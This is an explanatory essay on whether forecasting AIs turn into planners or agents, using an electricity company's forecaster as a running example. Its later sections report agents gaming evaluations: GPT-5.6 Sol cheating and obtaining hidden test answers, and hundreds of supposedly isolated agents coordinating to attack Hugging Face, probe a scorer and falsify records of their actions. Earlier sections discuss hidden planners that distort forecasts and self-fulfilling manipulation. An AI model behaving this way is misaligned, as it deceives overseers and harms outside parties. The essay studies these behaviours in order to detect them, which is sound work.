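A simpler result, for readers who doubt that C is small, is that the system becomes safe as the Predictor approaches Pₙ, provided that the guardrail would be adequate if it used Pₙ itself. That condition is also an assumption, and it could fail because many releases that are individually acceptable could together cause a disaster.

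### What the case assumes and leaves out

The case for accuracy assumes that the dataset is informative, that nobody has selected it to produce a harmful result, and that training gets close to Pₙ. It also assumes that the Predictor interprets a statement such as "the turbine is sound" as being about the turbine, even in subjects where nearly all the training data are claims. To encourage this, the design requires that the possible explanations for each claim include that the claim is true. A single fact about the turbine can explain a manager's email, an inspector's report and a sensor reading, so it should be a simpler explanation than a separate account of why each person said what they did. Bengio and colleagues say that developers still need to test this premise.

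The safety argument covers only goals that might arise inside the Predictor, not harm from honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, agents built on top of the Predictor, or several Predictors interacting. The team concedes that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words, but replies that a hidden goal would have to show up either in the explanations or as a coordinated pattern of errors. The question is then again how large R and C are.

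Another objection is that science requires choosing experiments, which looks like the work of an agent. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on similar grounds that good prediction requires planning. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold run searches and experiments and pass the results to the Predictor as evidence. If part of the scaffold learns which experiments to run, it should be judged by whether predictions improve, not by its effects on the world. But Konek and Levinstein's work suggests that a component that chooses actions to improve accuracy could also have reasons to change the world. The 2026 paper leaves the design of such agents to later work.

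*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical forum post about the 2025 version, argues that a system asked how to cure cancer might answer with instructions for building an agent. The guardrail would have to catch such an answer. The post also argues that a system can't learn causes from passive data without either making causal assumptions or taking actions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes usually come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The critic answered that a system relying on what people had already written would only index knowledge.

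The 2026 design partly answers this criticism, because the Predictor works with causal models and has to learn to answer questions about interventions. It can also learn from other people's experiments. If the electricity company's staff started the reserve station on random nights as a routine test, the records of those nights would help show what the station does. Without such records, the data may fit several causal models equally well, and the Predictor should remain uncertain or will have to rely on its starting assumptions.

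The 2026 paper reports no trained Predictor and no experiments. It gives requirements for marking claims and facts but no finished algorithm. It suggests fine-tuning an existing language model on data marked this way as a relatively easy test, although the design calls for training the Predictor from scratch. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. In September, Lu and Bengio (2026) were still describing design requirements in *AI Safety*. They suggested using the Predictor as one of several safeguards around AI agents. Before an agent installed a software patch, for example, the Predictor would estimate whether the patch was likely to fix the flaw or interrupt an essential service.

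### Questions to ask of any tool-like system

*Who picks the action?* If the company says an engineer does, the forecaster should check whether the engineer ever rejects a recommendation. An engineer who has approved all 500 recommendations may be doing no more than the added line of code would. In a simulation, the company can include a few plainly wrong recommendations and see whether the engineer notices.

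The forecaster needs to know what criterion the system uses to choose actions. If code picks the action, she should read the score it uses and predict that the system will sacrifice anything the score omits whenever doing so improves the score. If another language model picks the action, its criterion may not be written down anywhere, so she should test whether the combined system has stable goals.

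*Do results feed back into training?* She should ask how the developers chose the current version and whether users' ratings or the company's bills influenced them. If they didn't, she can judge the predictor by its accuracy and work out the system's choices from its forecasts and the score. If they did, she should look for forecasts that err in whichever direction improved those results, especially near the point where operators change their decision. If the operators act only on forecasts above 0.5, for example, she might find that record demand arrives on only 30% of the nights when the system gives it a probability of 0.6.

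## Checking for pressures that turn a predictor into a planner

Developers can keep the effects of a predictor's forecasts from influencing which version they end up with, but three arguments suggest that planning could develop anyway. A predictor with limited time has to choose what to compute and observe. The model that fits the data best may have a planner inside it. And a published forecast can change the event it describes, so a system could improve its score by influencing what happens. The forecaster at the electricity company can check for each of these pressures.

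### Choosing what to compute

A logical inductor never decides which computations are worth running, which is one reason nobody could use it. A practical predictor has to decide. Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out how an ideal system would do so. They treated each computation as an action, and measured its value by how much it should improve what the system does next, minus the cost of the time it takes:

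$$VOC(c) = E[U(a_c) - U(a_0)] - \text{cost}(c)$$

Here a₀ is the action the system would choose without the computation c, and a_c is the one it would choose afterwards.

A predictor's action is its forecast. Suppose the company's system has a credence of 0.7 that a cheap enough schedule for its power stations exists, so its expected Brier penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A full search would settle the question in ten minutes and reduce the penalty to 0. A rough check would take one minute and either raise the credence to 0.9, with probability 2/3, or lower it to 0.3, with probability 1/3, leaving an expected penalty of 0.13. The full search reduces the expected penalty by 0.021 per minute and the rough check by 0.08, so a system with many questions to answer should start with the rough check.

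A system that follows this rule maximizes expected utility, but it chooses only among computations, and its utility depends only on accuracy and time. Russell and Wefald approximated the rule, for example by looking only one step ahead, because working out the value of a computation can take longer than running it.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern describes choices a network can make at every stage of machine learning: which parts of its input to focus on, how long to keep computing, which examples to learn from and which new data to request. Gwern expects systems that learn to make these choices to predict better than systems that don't.

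Using earlier results to choose each test can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a turbine fails below some unknown temperature, and engineers want to locate that temperature to within a thousandth of the possible range. If they always test halfway between the coldest known success and the warmest known failure, ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If they tested at random temperatures, they would need a thousand or more.

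Gwern also offers a proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always refrain from acting, so it can do anything a tool can do, and sometimes acting will help. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to refrain, and it relies on a very broad notion of action. If focusing on one part of a sentence counts as an action, nearly every modern language model is an agent, and being an agent in this sense is little evidence that a system has aims in the world.

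Gwern's economic argument is easier to accept. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each decision, a faster AI can at most double the pace. People also make mistakes. Gwern recounts that by about 2007, players in chess tournaments that allowed them to consult programs were losing games through errors as trivial as misclicks. Drexler's services model implies that specialized tools will still do well, and Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to AIs that act without approval. But Gwern's argument is about what people will build around a predictor, and it would hold even if the predictor itself never changed. The forecaster can check for this pressure by timing the company's decisions. If a forecast takes one minute and the engineer's review takes nine, the forecaster should expect somebody to propose removing the review.

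### Whether the planning spreads

*some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a forum post, links choosing computations to acting on the world. A consequentialist, in this sense, picks its outputs for their effects and doesn't ignore any route to its objective. According to the post, training has already shaped thousands of small decisions about where to look and what to compute to improve accuracy. If the system later becomes able to take over more hardware, it would naturally generalize by using that ability to improve accuracy too.

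A predictor that chooses which computations to run could also plan to gain control of more computers, but choosing computations well doesn't require such planning. The system needs only a list of computations and an estimate of how much each will improve the current answer. For example, a network could learn which weather simulations to run from how much each one improved the forecast. That training doesn't involve comparing worlds in which the network controls more or fewer computers.

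The risk is greater when the list includes actions outside the computer. Suppose the chance of record demand tomorrow is 0.3, and the system can read another sensor or cap customers' demand. Reading the sensor would move the system's credence to 0.1 or 0.7, leaving an expected penalty of 0.13. Capping demand would make a record impossible and reduce the penalty to 0. A component that learned to choose the actions that make the forecasts most accurate would therefore cap demand.

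Advice can have a similar effect. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of someone asking a planning tool how best to reach a goal with the resources at hand. The tool is one of those resources, possibly the most powerful, so the best plan may be to put it in charge.

To check for this pressure, the forecaster can list everything the system can choose and mark the choices that affect more than its own calculations. In a simulation, she can then offer it extra computing time, sensor readings and the demand cap, and score only its forecasts. If its planning is confined to the current question, it will use the time and the sensors until they stop improving the answer. If it caps demand, or gathers resources that can't help with that question, its planning has spread beyond the question. Outside the simulation, she should remove the demand cap from the system's options.

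### A planner inside the best model

The same forum post argues that a predictor trained only on past data may still become a consequentialist. Hard prediction problems favour general methods of reasoning, and a sufficiently general reasoner could work out that its forecasts will have effects once somebody uses them. It could not exploit this during training, so its forecasts there would match those of a harmless predictor.

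A commenter replied that training improves a network in small steps. Before the network contained a planner that could always tell whether it was in training, it would contain a clumsy one that sometimes guessed wrong and distorted a forecast to influence the world. The distortion would increase the penalty, and training would weaken whatever caused it. The commenter added that a model that predicted well in training and crashed after deployment would get the same perfect score as the planner that could always tell, so the score is no particular reason to expect a planner.

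The post's author replied that a planner too simple to see the opportunity to influence the world wouldn't make those mistakes, and might see it only once it could also hide. The commenter's argument works against planners that try to influence the world too early, but not against one that first tries when it can succeed. Training scores can't distinguish that planner from a harmless predictor. The outcome then depends on which is easier for the training method to find, and neither side offered an experiment to test this.

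A predictor may also have to plan because it has to predict people who plan. To forecast how a mathematician will answer a hard problem, it may need to break the problem into parts and solve them. A system could be good at this kind of planning but poor at inferring people's goals. It would usually predict people's plans correctly but sometimes produce a competent plan for the wrong goal.

GPT-3 provides some evidence for this milder claim. It was trained only to predict text, but it turned out to be good at imitating agents. Until then, Gwern had thought the danger of planning inside a tool was mostly theoretical. This is evidence that a predictor can plan on behalf of the characters it imitates, but not that it has aims of its own.

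### Agents among the hypotheses

A stranger version of the argument concerns an ideal predictor that considers every possible program. The *universal prior*, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. The predictor averages the forecasts of all the programs that have fitted the data so far. According to *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a sceptical forum post, Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that this prior may be "malign". The argument has four steps:

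1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings evolve in some of them.
2. Some of these beings realize that people elsewhere may be using the universal prior to make important decisions.
3. They arrange for their universe's output to match the data those people are observing, so their program keeps its weight.
4. At an important moment, they change the output to influence a decision.

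Xu stresses in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that a universe can take very few bits to specify. An honest program, however, has to single out one sensor on one planet. Suppose that takes 50 bits for the company's demand meter. A program containing agents might need only 30, because the agents work out which data matter to somebody. It would then start with 2²⁰, or about a million, times the honest program's weight, and accurate data would never reduce that advantage.

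One objection is that the agents can't see their program's output. They would have to guess which features of their universe it records and how it encodes them, so they could hardly control it. Defenders answer that the agents could send the same message through many simple channels at once, and that they only have to do better than chance. The agents may still have some influence, then, but how much depends on bit counts that nobody knows how to estimate.

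Computation is a more serious obstacle. Nobody can compute the universal prior, including agents inside a program, so those agents would have to guess how other people's approximations behave. A neural network with a limited number of steps per forecast also can't simulate a universe to predict a meter reading. Because of these limits, the argument gives little reason to expect hidden civilizations in the electricity company's system, but it is still a good reason not to assume that an ideal predictor would be harmless just because its designers specified only accuracy.

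To look for a hidden planner, the forecaster needs situations in which it would gain from distorting its forecasts. She can ask about events whose outcomes she knows but the system doesn't, and describe each one twice, first as an exercise with old data and then as a live decision with a lot at stake. A system that only predicts should make similar errors in both versions. If a system distorts one high-stakes forecast in a thousand, 3,000 high-stakes questions have a 95% chance of producing at least one distortion. But she still has to recognize it, and her questions have to resemble the ones that would trigger it. It would help to compare the answers with those of a separately trained predictor, which is less likely to share a hidden aim.

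### Forecasts that change the event

Performative prediction happens when a forecast changes the probability of what it forecasts. Juan Perdomo and colleagues formalized the idea in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a credit-scoring model that stops working because customers change their finances to suit it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a cycle in which the changed behaviour becomes training data for the next model.

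According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. Suppose an electricity company asks customers to cut their use whenever the forecast chance of record demand is above 0.5. The true chance is 0.2 if it asks and 0.8 if it doesn't. Any forecast above 0.5 therefore makes the true chance 0.2, and any other forecast makes it 0.8, so no single number can be right.

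*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) handles such cases with conditional forecasts. Here the system would report 0.2 if the company asks and 0.8 if it doesn't, and both numbers would be correct. If people respond smoothly to the forecast instead of at a sharp threshold, at least one accurate forecast always exists. This follows from the same fixed-point theorem used to set a logical inductor's prices.

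There may be several accurate forecasts. Let f(p) be the probability of an event once somebody has published the forecast p. The forecast is self-fulfilling if f(p) = p, and its expected Brier penalty is

$$f(p)\,(1-f(p)) + (p-f(p))^2$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the event is. It is fixed in ordinary forecasting, but here a forecaster can lower it by making the event more predictable.

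Suppose a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it announces 0.02, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 0.02. If it announces 0.90, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 0.90. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the expected squared-error penalty is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 for the first and 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 for the second. Someone who keeps the version with the better realized score will therefore tend to keep the one that calms depositors.

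That result is lucky, because the more certain outcome gets the better score whether or not it is good for anyone. If the two self-fulfilling forecasts were 0.10 and 0.98, the penalties would be 0.09 and 0.0196, and the same selection would favour the version that almost guarantees a run.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use a smoother bank run:

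$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

The self-fulfilling forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, but none of them has the lowest expected penalty. Announcing that a run is certain raises its probability to 0.946 and gives an expected penalty of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 0.1 or 0.9. A system that chose its forecasts for their score would therefore cause a panic and overstate the probability of a run. Emily faces the same kind of bribe in Greaves's garden example.

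### When training would favour such forecasts

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about a company that worries whether a machine built only to reduce prediction errors will come to prefer predictions that make themselves true. Ordinary training doesn't directly create that preference, because it compares each forecast with an outcome that has already happened. But suppose the newspaper retrains its AI repeatedly, and each version learns to forecast the chance of a run that the previous version's forecasts produced. With the smooth bank run, a first forecast of 0.5 leads to 0.476 and eventually to about 0.1, while a first forecast of 0.7 leads to 0.718 and eventually to about 0.9. In both cases the forecasts come to match the chance of a run that they produce, but the first forecast determines whether the bank is likely to fail.

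Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways in which a predictor could nevertheless come to steer outcomes:

- It searches over possible forecasts and picks the one with the best expected score, either by design or because it learned to.
- Developers or markets select among predictors by how well they score in use.
- It learns from historical data but generalizes to exploiting its influence once it has some.
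- Developers build it by some method other than small gradient-based corrections.

Hudson tested the effect in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models predicted the outcome of each action, and a simulated user chose an action partly based on those predictions. Hudson deliberately let training account for how a forecast would change the user's choice. The models became very accurate about the actions the user took, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply. The user's results also stopped improving early. The experiment shows that models can learn to manipulate a user when training creates the incentive, but it does not measure how often ordinary training creates it.

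### How far a better score can help

Even when a forecast only weakly influences the outcome, a predictor can score better by forecasting dishonestly. Suppose 0.3 is the only self-fulfilling forecast, and the true chance moves by a fifth as much as the forecast does. Under the Brier score, the best forecast is then about 0.233, although the true chance is about 0.287. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such cases exist for every strictly proper scoring rule. In their simulations of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecasts differed from the true probabilities by an average distance of 0.10.

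For yes-or-no events, a suitable score can provably bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as the user likes, provided there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect the event. But under such scores, the penalty for the same error can vary greatly with the true chance. Suppose the true chance moves at most half as much as the forecast, and the user wants errors below 0.01. The score used in the proof then penalizes a small misreport about 65 times as much when the true chance is 2/3 as when it is 1/2, so an AI trained on it might forecast poorly near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can guarantee errors as small as the user likes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to the yes-or-no case and finds a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation.

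Even honest forecasts can be uninformative when they affect the outcome. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* gives examples in which forecasts match the true probabilities perfectly but explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, if every bank's chance of a run became whatever a newspaper announced, the newspaper could announce 0.5 for all of them and be exactly right without helping anyone tell a sound bank from a weak one.

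Stuart Armstrong's *counterfactual oracle* avoids the incentive to influence events by forecasting what would happen if nobody saw the answer. A machine hides some forecasts at random, and developers score only those. A hidden forecast can't influence the event, so the system can improve its score only by being accurate.

The discussion below *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* raises several difficulties:

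- A blank screen is also information. If operators see no forecast, they may take precautions they would otherwise have skipped.
- The system must care only about its current score. Otherwise it could use today's visible answer to make tomorrow's questions easier.
- It could still affect the world in other ways, for example by interfering with the computer it runs on.

One commenter suggested forecasting what would happen after each action the operators could take, instead of after a blank answer. But the commenter then noticed that if the operators always took the action with the best forecast, they would have the same effect as the added line of code that turns a tool into a maximizer.

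Conditional forecasts also create a new incentive to lie. Hudson repeats an example in which a user wants a certain outcome, which has a 50% chance after action 1 and a 25% chance after action 2. If the predictor is honest, the user chooses action 1, and the predictor's expected logarithmic penalty is 0.69. If it instead reports a 20% chance for action 1, the user chooses action 2, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected penalty is only 0.56. The false forecast isn't penalized because nobody finds out what would have happened after action 1.

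Hudson's remedy is to give each of two or more predictors its own score minus the average of the others' scores. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the user towards a more predictable action, because doing so improves every predictor's score equally. In the same artificial environment, models trained this way did not learn to manipulate the user, and models that had already learned to do so stopped. The main theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, which real ones don't.

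The electricity company's first step is to measure whether its forecasts influence demand. On nights when a mistake would do little harm, the forecaster can randomize whether staff and customers see the forecast. Suppose record demand arrives on 30% of 200 nights when they don't see it and on 20% of 200 similar nights when they do. Chance would seldom produce so large a difference, so the forecasts probably do affect demand. The forecaster should then check whether the published forecasts err in the direction that makes demand more predictable, and whether the system gives different numbers when its input indicates that nobody will read them.

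She should also change how the company compares new versions of the system. If each version runs the grid for a month, one may score best by making demand easier to predict. The company can instead have all the new versions forecast the same nights while staff see only the current version's forecasts. The new versions then can't affect the outcomes the company uses to choose between them.

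## Judging an agent trained by reinforcement

When developers train an agent by reinforcement, the reward is meant to depend on what the agent brings about, whereas developers who want an honest predictor have to stop its forecasts from influencing their own score. If the electricity company's system is going to run the power stations, its developers can let it manage thousands of simulated nights, add up the costs of each night, and reinforce whatever it did on the cheap ones.

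### What reinforcement strengthens

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and after each attempt the training method changes the model in proportion to

$$(R-b)\,\nabla \ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here π(a|s) is the probability the model gave to the actions a it took in situation s, and ∇ is the change to the model that would raise this probability fastest. R is the reward for the attempt, and b is the average reward for similar attempts. Training makes actions more likely if they led to an above-average reward and less likely if they led to a below-average one.

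Suppose four simulated nights cost $30,000, $20,000, $20,000 and $10,000. The average is $20,000, so training makes the agent's actions on the $10,000 night more likely. This happens whether the agent got the low figure by scheduling the stations well, cutting off a hospital, or altering the record of the bill. In pretraining, by contrast, the model cannot change the text it is scored on.

Rewarding results also pushes an agent toward consistent trade-offs, a pressure that the coherence arguments need and a pure predictor lacks. Adding fuel, payments and shortages into one bill sets an exchange rate between them, and an agent that fell for a money pump in training would receive less reward than one that didn't. But this pressure applies only to trade-offs that come up in training and affect the reward. If the bill leaves out noise, training gives the agent no particular rate for trading noise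 against fuel.

### Rewarding a forecast for its score

Developers can use the same training method on forecasts, and the result is then a better predictor. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model from the Qwen3 family on about 52,000 questions that other models had written from news articles. About 65% of the answers were names of people or places. The model gave one answer and a probability q that the answer was right. Its score was

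$$S = \begin{cases} 1-(1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

If an answer has a true chance p of being right and the model reports credence q, the expected score is 2pq − q². This is highest at q = p, where it equals p², so the model does best by choosing the most likely answer and reporting its actual credence.

The researchers compared three rewards. The first rewarded only right answers, so the reported probability q had no effect on the reward, and the model's average score on validation questions fell below the zero it could have earned by always reporting q = 0. The second rewarded only the score, and the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns an expected score of 0.01, so guessing added little reward. The third combined the two by adding one point to the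 score for a right answer, which raises the expected reward for the same guess to 0.11 without changing the best q. With this reward, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers and the overall results were the best of the three.

On 302 new questions about events from May to August 2025, the trained model scored better than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. The effect on contradictory odds is less clear. The main text reports a 44% improvement on a measure of how far a bettor could exploit the forecasts, but the detailed results show the average falling by only 15%, from 0.031 to 0.026. Contradictions between the forecast for "A and B" and the separate forecasts for A and B fell by 75%, but contradictions between the forecasts for an event and its negation grew by 46%. The reward did not depend on whether the forecasts for an event and its negation were consistent, so training could remove these contradictions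 only by making the forecasts more accurate.

This training is more like pretraining than like running power stations, because the model forecast events that were already over, so nothing it wrote could change them. But the training still reinforced whatever earned the reward. Over 40% of the selected questions at first contained their own answers, and a model trained on such questions got worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for leaked answers.

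### Whether reward becomes the goal

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that an agent trained by reinforcement does not necessarily want reward, though people often say it does. Reward is a number that the training method uses to change the agent, and it strengthens whatever computation came before it. Turner imagined a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations at those moments concern rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those computations. The robot may later learn what the button does, but it has never been rewarded for pressing it, so it has no particular reason to. It might even avoid the button, as a person might avoid an addictive drug, because pressing it would change what the robot pursues.

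Ajeya Cotra, another AI safety researcher, described how reward could become the goal anyway. Human graders make mistakes, so an agent that works out what they will reward gets more reward than one that does what they meant. With enough such mistakes, training would favour the agent that aims for reward. Another reply is that some agents, such as game-playing programs, explicitly search for actions with a high predicted reward. Turner's argument is compatible with both, since he claimed only that reward doesn't automatically become the goal.

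The disagreement therefore depends on what happened during training. Suppose the company's agent earns its reward based on a database of bills. An agent that tries to save fuel and an agent that tries to get low numbers into the database earn the same reward as long as the database is accurate. If the agent sometimes altered the database during training without anyone noticing, training reinforced that behavior. To predict which kind of agent she has, the forecaster should ask how often the developers found attempts to fool the scoring and what reward those attempts received.

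### Knowing what to do and doing it

Reinforcement can also make a model act on what it already knows. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Google's Gemma 2 models on a simple problem of trial and error. A model faces several buttons with different average payoffs, which it doesn't know, and has 50 presses. A good player tries the unfamiliar buttons before settling on one. A standard method gives each button the value

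$$\bar r + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

and presses the button with the highest value. Here r̄ is the button's average payoff so far, n is how often the player has pressed it, and t is the total number of presses. A button that nobody has tried has an infinite value.

The researchers told the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to write out this method, calculate the values and act on them. By their count, 87% of its calculations picked out the right button. But the breakdown in the conference version of *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2026) shows that the model both calculated correctly and pressed the right button in only 22% of all presses. In another 58%, it calculated correctly but instead pressed the best button it had already tried. In one example, the model calculated infinite values for the untried buttons, wrote that it would explore them later, and pressed green again.

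Schmied and colleagues ran reinforcement learning only on the two smaller models, and their 2025 paper does not report comparable figures for how often the models calculated correctly and how often they acted correctly after training. The evidence that training narrows the gap between the two is therefore indirect. After training, both models' results were closer to those of the best possible play, and the smallest model tried about 12 percentage points more of the buttons. At noughts and crosses against a random opponent, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1, the smallest model's average result rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a near-perfect opponent, it went from losing almost every game to drawing.

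The details of the reward mattered. A bonus for pressing untried buttons during training raised the share of buttons a model tried from about 50% to 70%. Reinforcement wasn't the only remedy, since models that learned by imitating an expert player did about as well as the expert. These are small models from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The experiment shows that a model's correct calculation is not enough to predict its action, and that training on results can make its actions match its calculations on the kind of task the training covers.

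### A task horizon that depends on the marking

Stronger agents raise a different problem because they may pursue the reward in ways nobody intended. In June, METR (2026), an organization that tests frontier AI systems, tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. METR's *50% time horizon* is the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this length is the time a person would need, not how long the agent can run.

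The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same scaffold. It exploited faults in the test environment or used strategies that the task ruled out, and in some cases it obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. The estimate depended mostly on how METR marked these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
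|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. Excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also believes the scaffold's prompts and the tasks' wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model. OpenAI had the right to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

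The 11.3-hour figure is more useful for deciding how much work to give the agent, because it measures work done as intended. The gap between the top and bottom rows shows how much of the agent's apparent success could disappear when someone checks how the agent achieved it.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

A larger case came in July, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for a general way to get a passing score on tasks they couldn't solve. METR judged that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding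 the implementation of the scorer", not by a wish to steal answers.

Within hours the agents had worked out answers that would have passed, but they mistakenly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never implemented this check, so much of the scheming was meant to get around something that didn't exist. The agents were purposeful, and their actions made sense given their beliefs, but they weren't instrumentally efficient relative to an observer who knew how the scoring worked, because that observer could have named a far simpler strategy.

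At least a fifth of the agents that METR studied showed clear interest in falsifying the records of their actions, which they expected the scorer to read. They didn't seem interested in falsifying their written reasoning, although it openly described the plan. METR suggests that they may have learned in training not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. If so, the reward influenced what the agents wanted to hide.

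They also recognized that the attack was outside their tasks and unethical. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time still joined quickly. According to METR, they did so because they believed the research would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

METR had six days on OpenAI's premises and more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so it left much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. The broad course of events is much better established than the motives of the agents in the transcripts.

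### One task or one utility

When one method failed, the agents tried others to reach the same result, which is a sign of a stable goal. But the task had supplied that goal, which was a passing score. Since all of the agents were working on the same benchmark, the incident can't show what the same models would pursue while planning deliveries or answering medical questions.

At least three descriptions fit what happened:

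- *Each agent wanted its own task to pass.* This explains most of the effort. It doesn't easily explain why some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances in order to learn something for the group.
- *The agents wanted as many tasks as possible to pass.* This explains the sacrifices, and it is closer to a single utility function shared across tasks.
- *Training had left them with strong habits*, such as persisting, using any information within reach and answering requests from other agents. This explains why they helped each other, and it predicts that their behaviour would change more from one setting to the next.

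In many of the sacrifices, the agent probably had little to lose, which weakens what looks like the best evidence for a wider aim. Agents recruiting for the experiments looked for others with little budget left, and told at least one that it had no score left to lose. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 0.02 chance of passing, and that a risky experiment has a 0.05 chance of letting 100 other agents pass. If it runs the experiment, it gives up its own 0.02 chance for an expected five passes by others. It should therefore accept if it values another agent's pass at more than 0.4% of its own, so the choice reveals very little about what it values.

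METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded the most useful questions: whether the conduct was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the conduct. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened such behaviour.

This is strong evidence that current agents can pursue a score persistently and inventively within a task, but weak evidence that one stable utility function explains their choices across tasks. Hägele and colleagues found that errors scatter more as tasks get longer, which is a further reason not to assume a single aim behind every failure. Even so, an aim that lasts only as long as the task can do serious damage if the task lasts several days, as in the Hugging Face case.

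The forecaster can use simulated tasks to tell which description fits the agent. She can tell the agent that nobody will score this run and see whether it still interferes with the scoring. She can give it two unrelated tasks with too little time for both, then check whether it trades one against the other at the same rate when the wording changes. She can also end a task, leave the agent running, and see whether it keeps trying to affect the result.

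### Judging a mixed system part by part

A frontier agent is usually a pretrained model with reinforcement on top, inside a scaffold that gives it tools, instructions and repeated attempts. Each part can be responsible for a different piece of its behaviour, so the forecaster should change one part at a time:

| Part | What it mainly contributes | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Knowledge, and the ability to imitate many characters | Ask for forecasts with no action attached, and score them |
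| Reinforcement | Persistence towards whatever earned reward | Run the model from before and after this training on the same tasks |
| Scaffold | Tools, stated goals, memory and retries | Keep the model and change the instructions or the tools |

She may have to ask the developer for the earlier version of the model, or use an open model whose developers have published both.

Suppose an evaluator counts the simulated runs in which the agent takes a forbidden shortcut. With neutral instructions, the model does so in 1% of runs before reinforcement and 6% after. With instructions to get the best score by any means, it does so in 3% of runs before reinforcement and 20% after. The change in instructions adds two percentage points for the earlier model but fourteen for the reinforced one. Testing only the reinforced model with neutral instructions, or only the earlier model with the best-score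 instructions, would have missed most of the problem. Returning to neutral instructions would prevent most of the reinforced model's shortcuts.

A scaffold can also select for results when training never did. If an agent cheats in 2% of its attempts, and cheating always gets the top score, there is about a 64% chance that a scaffold that runs 50 attempts and keeps the best will have at least one cheating attempt to choose from. The company would see misconduct far more often than a test of single attempts suggests.

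When a reward is at stake, the agent may not report what its model of the environment implies, even if that model is accurate. The forecaster should therefore compare the forecasts the agent only reports with those it will also act on, and correct for any consistent difference.

### The forecasting rule

The forecaster should predict that the agent will do whatever tends to earn a high score on tasks like those in its training, including by methods nobody listed. She should expect it to neglect anything the score doesn't measure. On familiar tasks, she should hesitate to assume it will miss a strategy she can think of, unless it misunderstands the scoring. She shouldn't assume that its aim in one task will carry over to the next until she has tested this.

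Some signs mean that she should rely more on the model of a single stable maximizer:

- *The same unrequested result in unrelated tasks*, such as more computing time or access, especially when it doesn't help with the work.
- *Effort that outlasts the task*, or that continues after the agent learns that the score won't count.
- *Steady rates of exchange between tasks*, which stay the same when the instructions, tools and wording change.
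- *Concealment aimed at people*. In the transcripts METR saw, the agents' stated reason for falsifying records was always to fool the automated scorer.
- *Misconduct that disappears without an explanation.* METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were fairly easy to see, and said that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer, because they might have learned to avoid detection.
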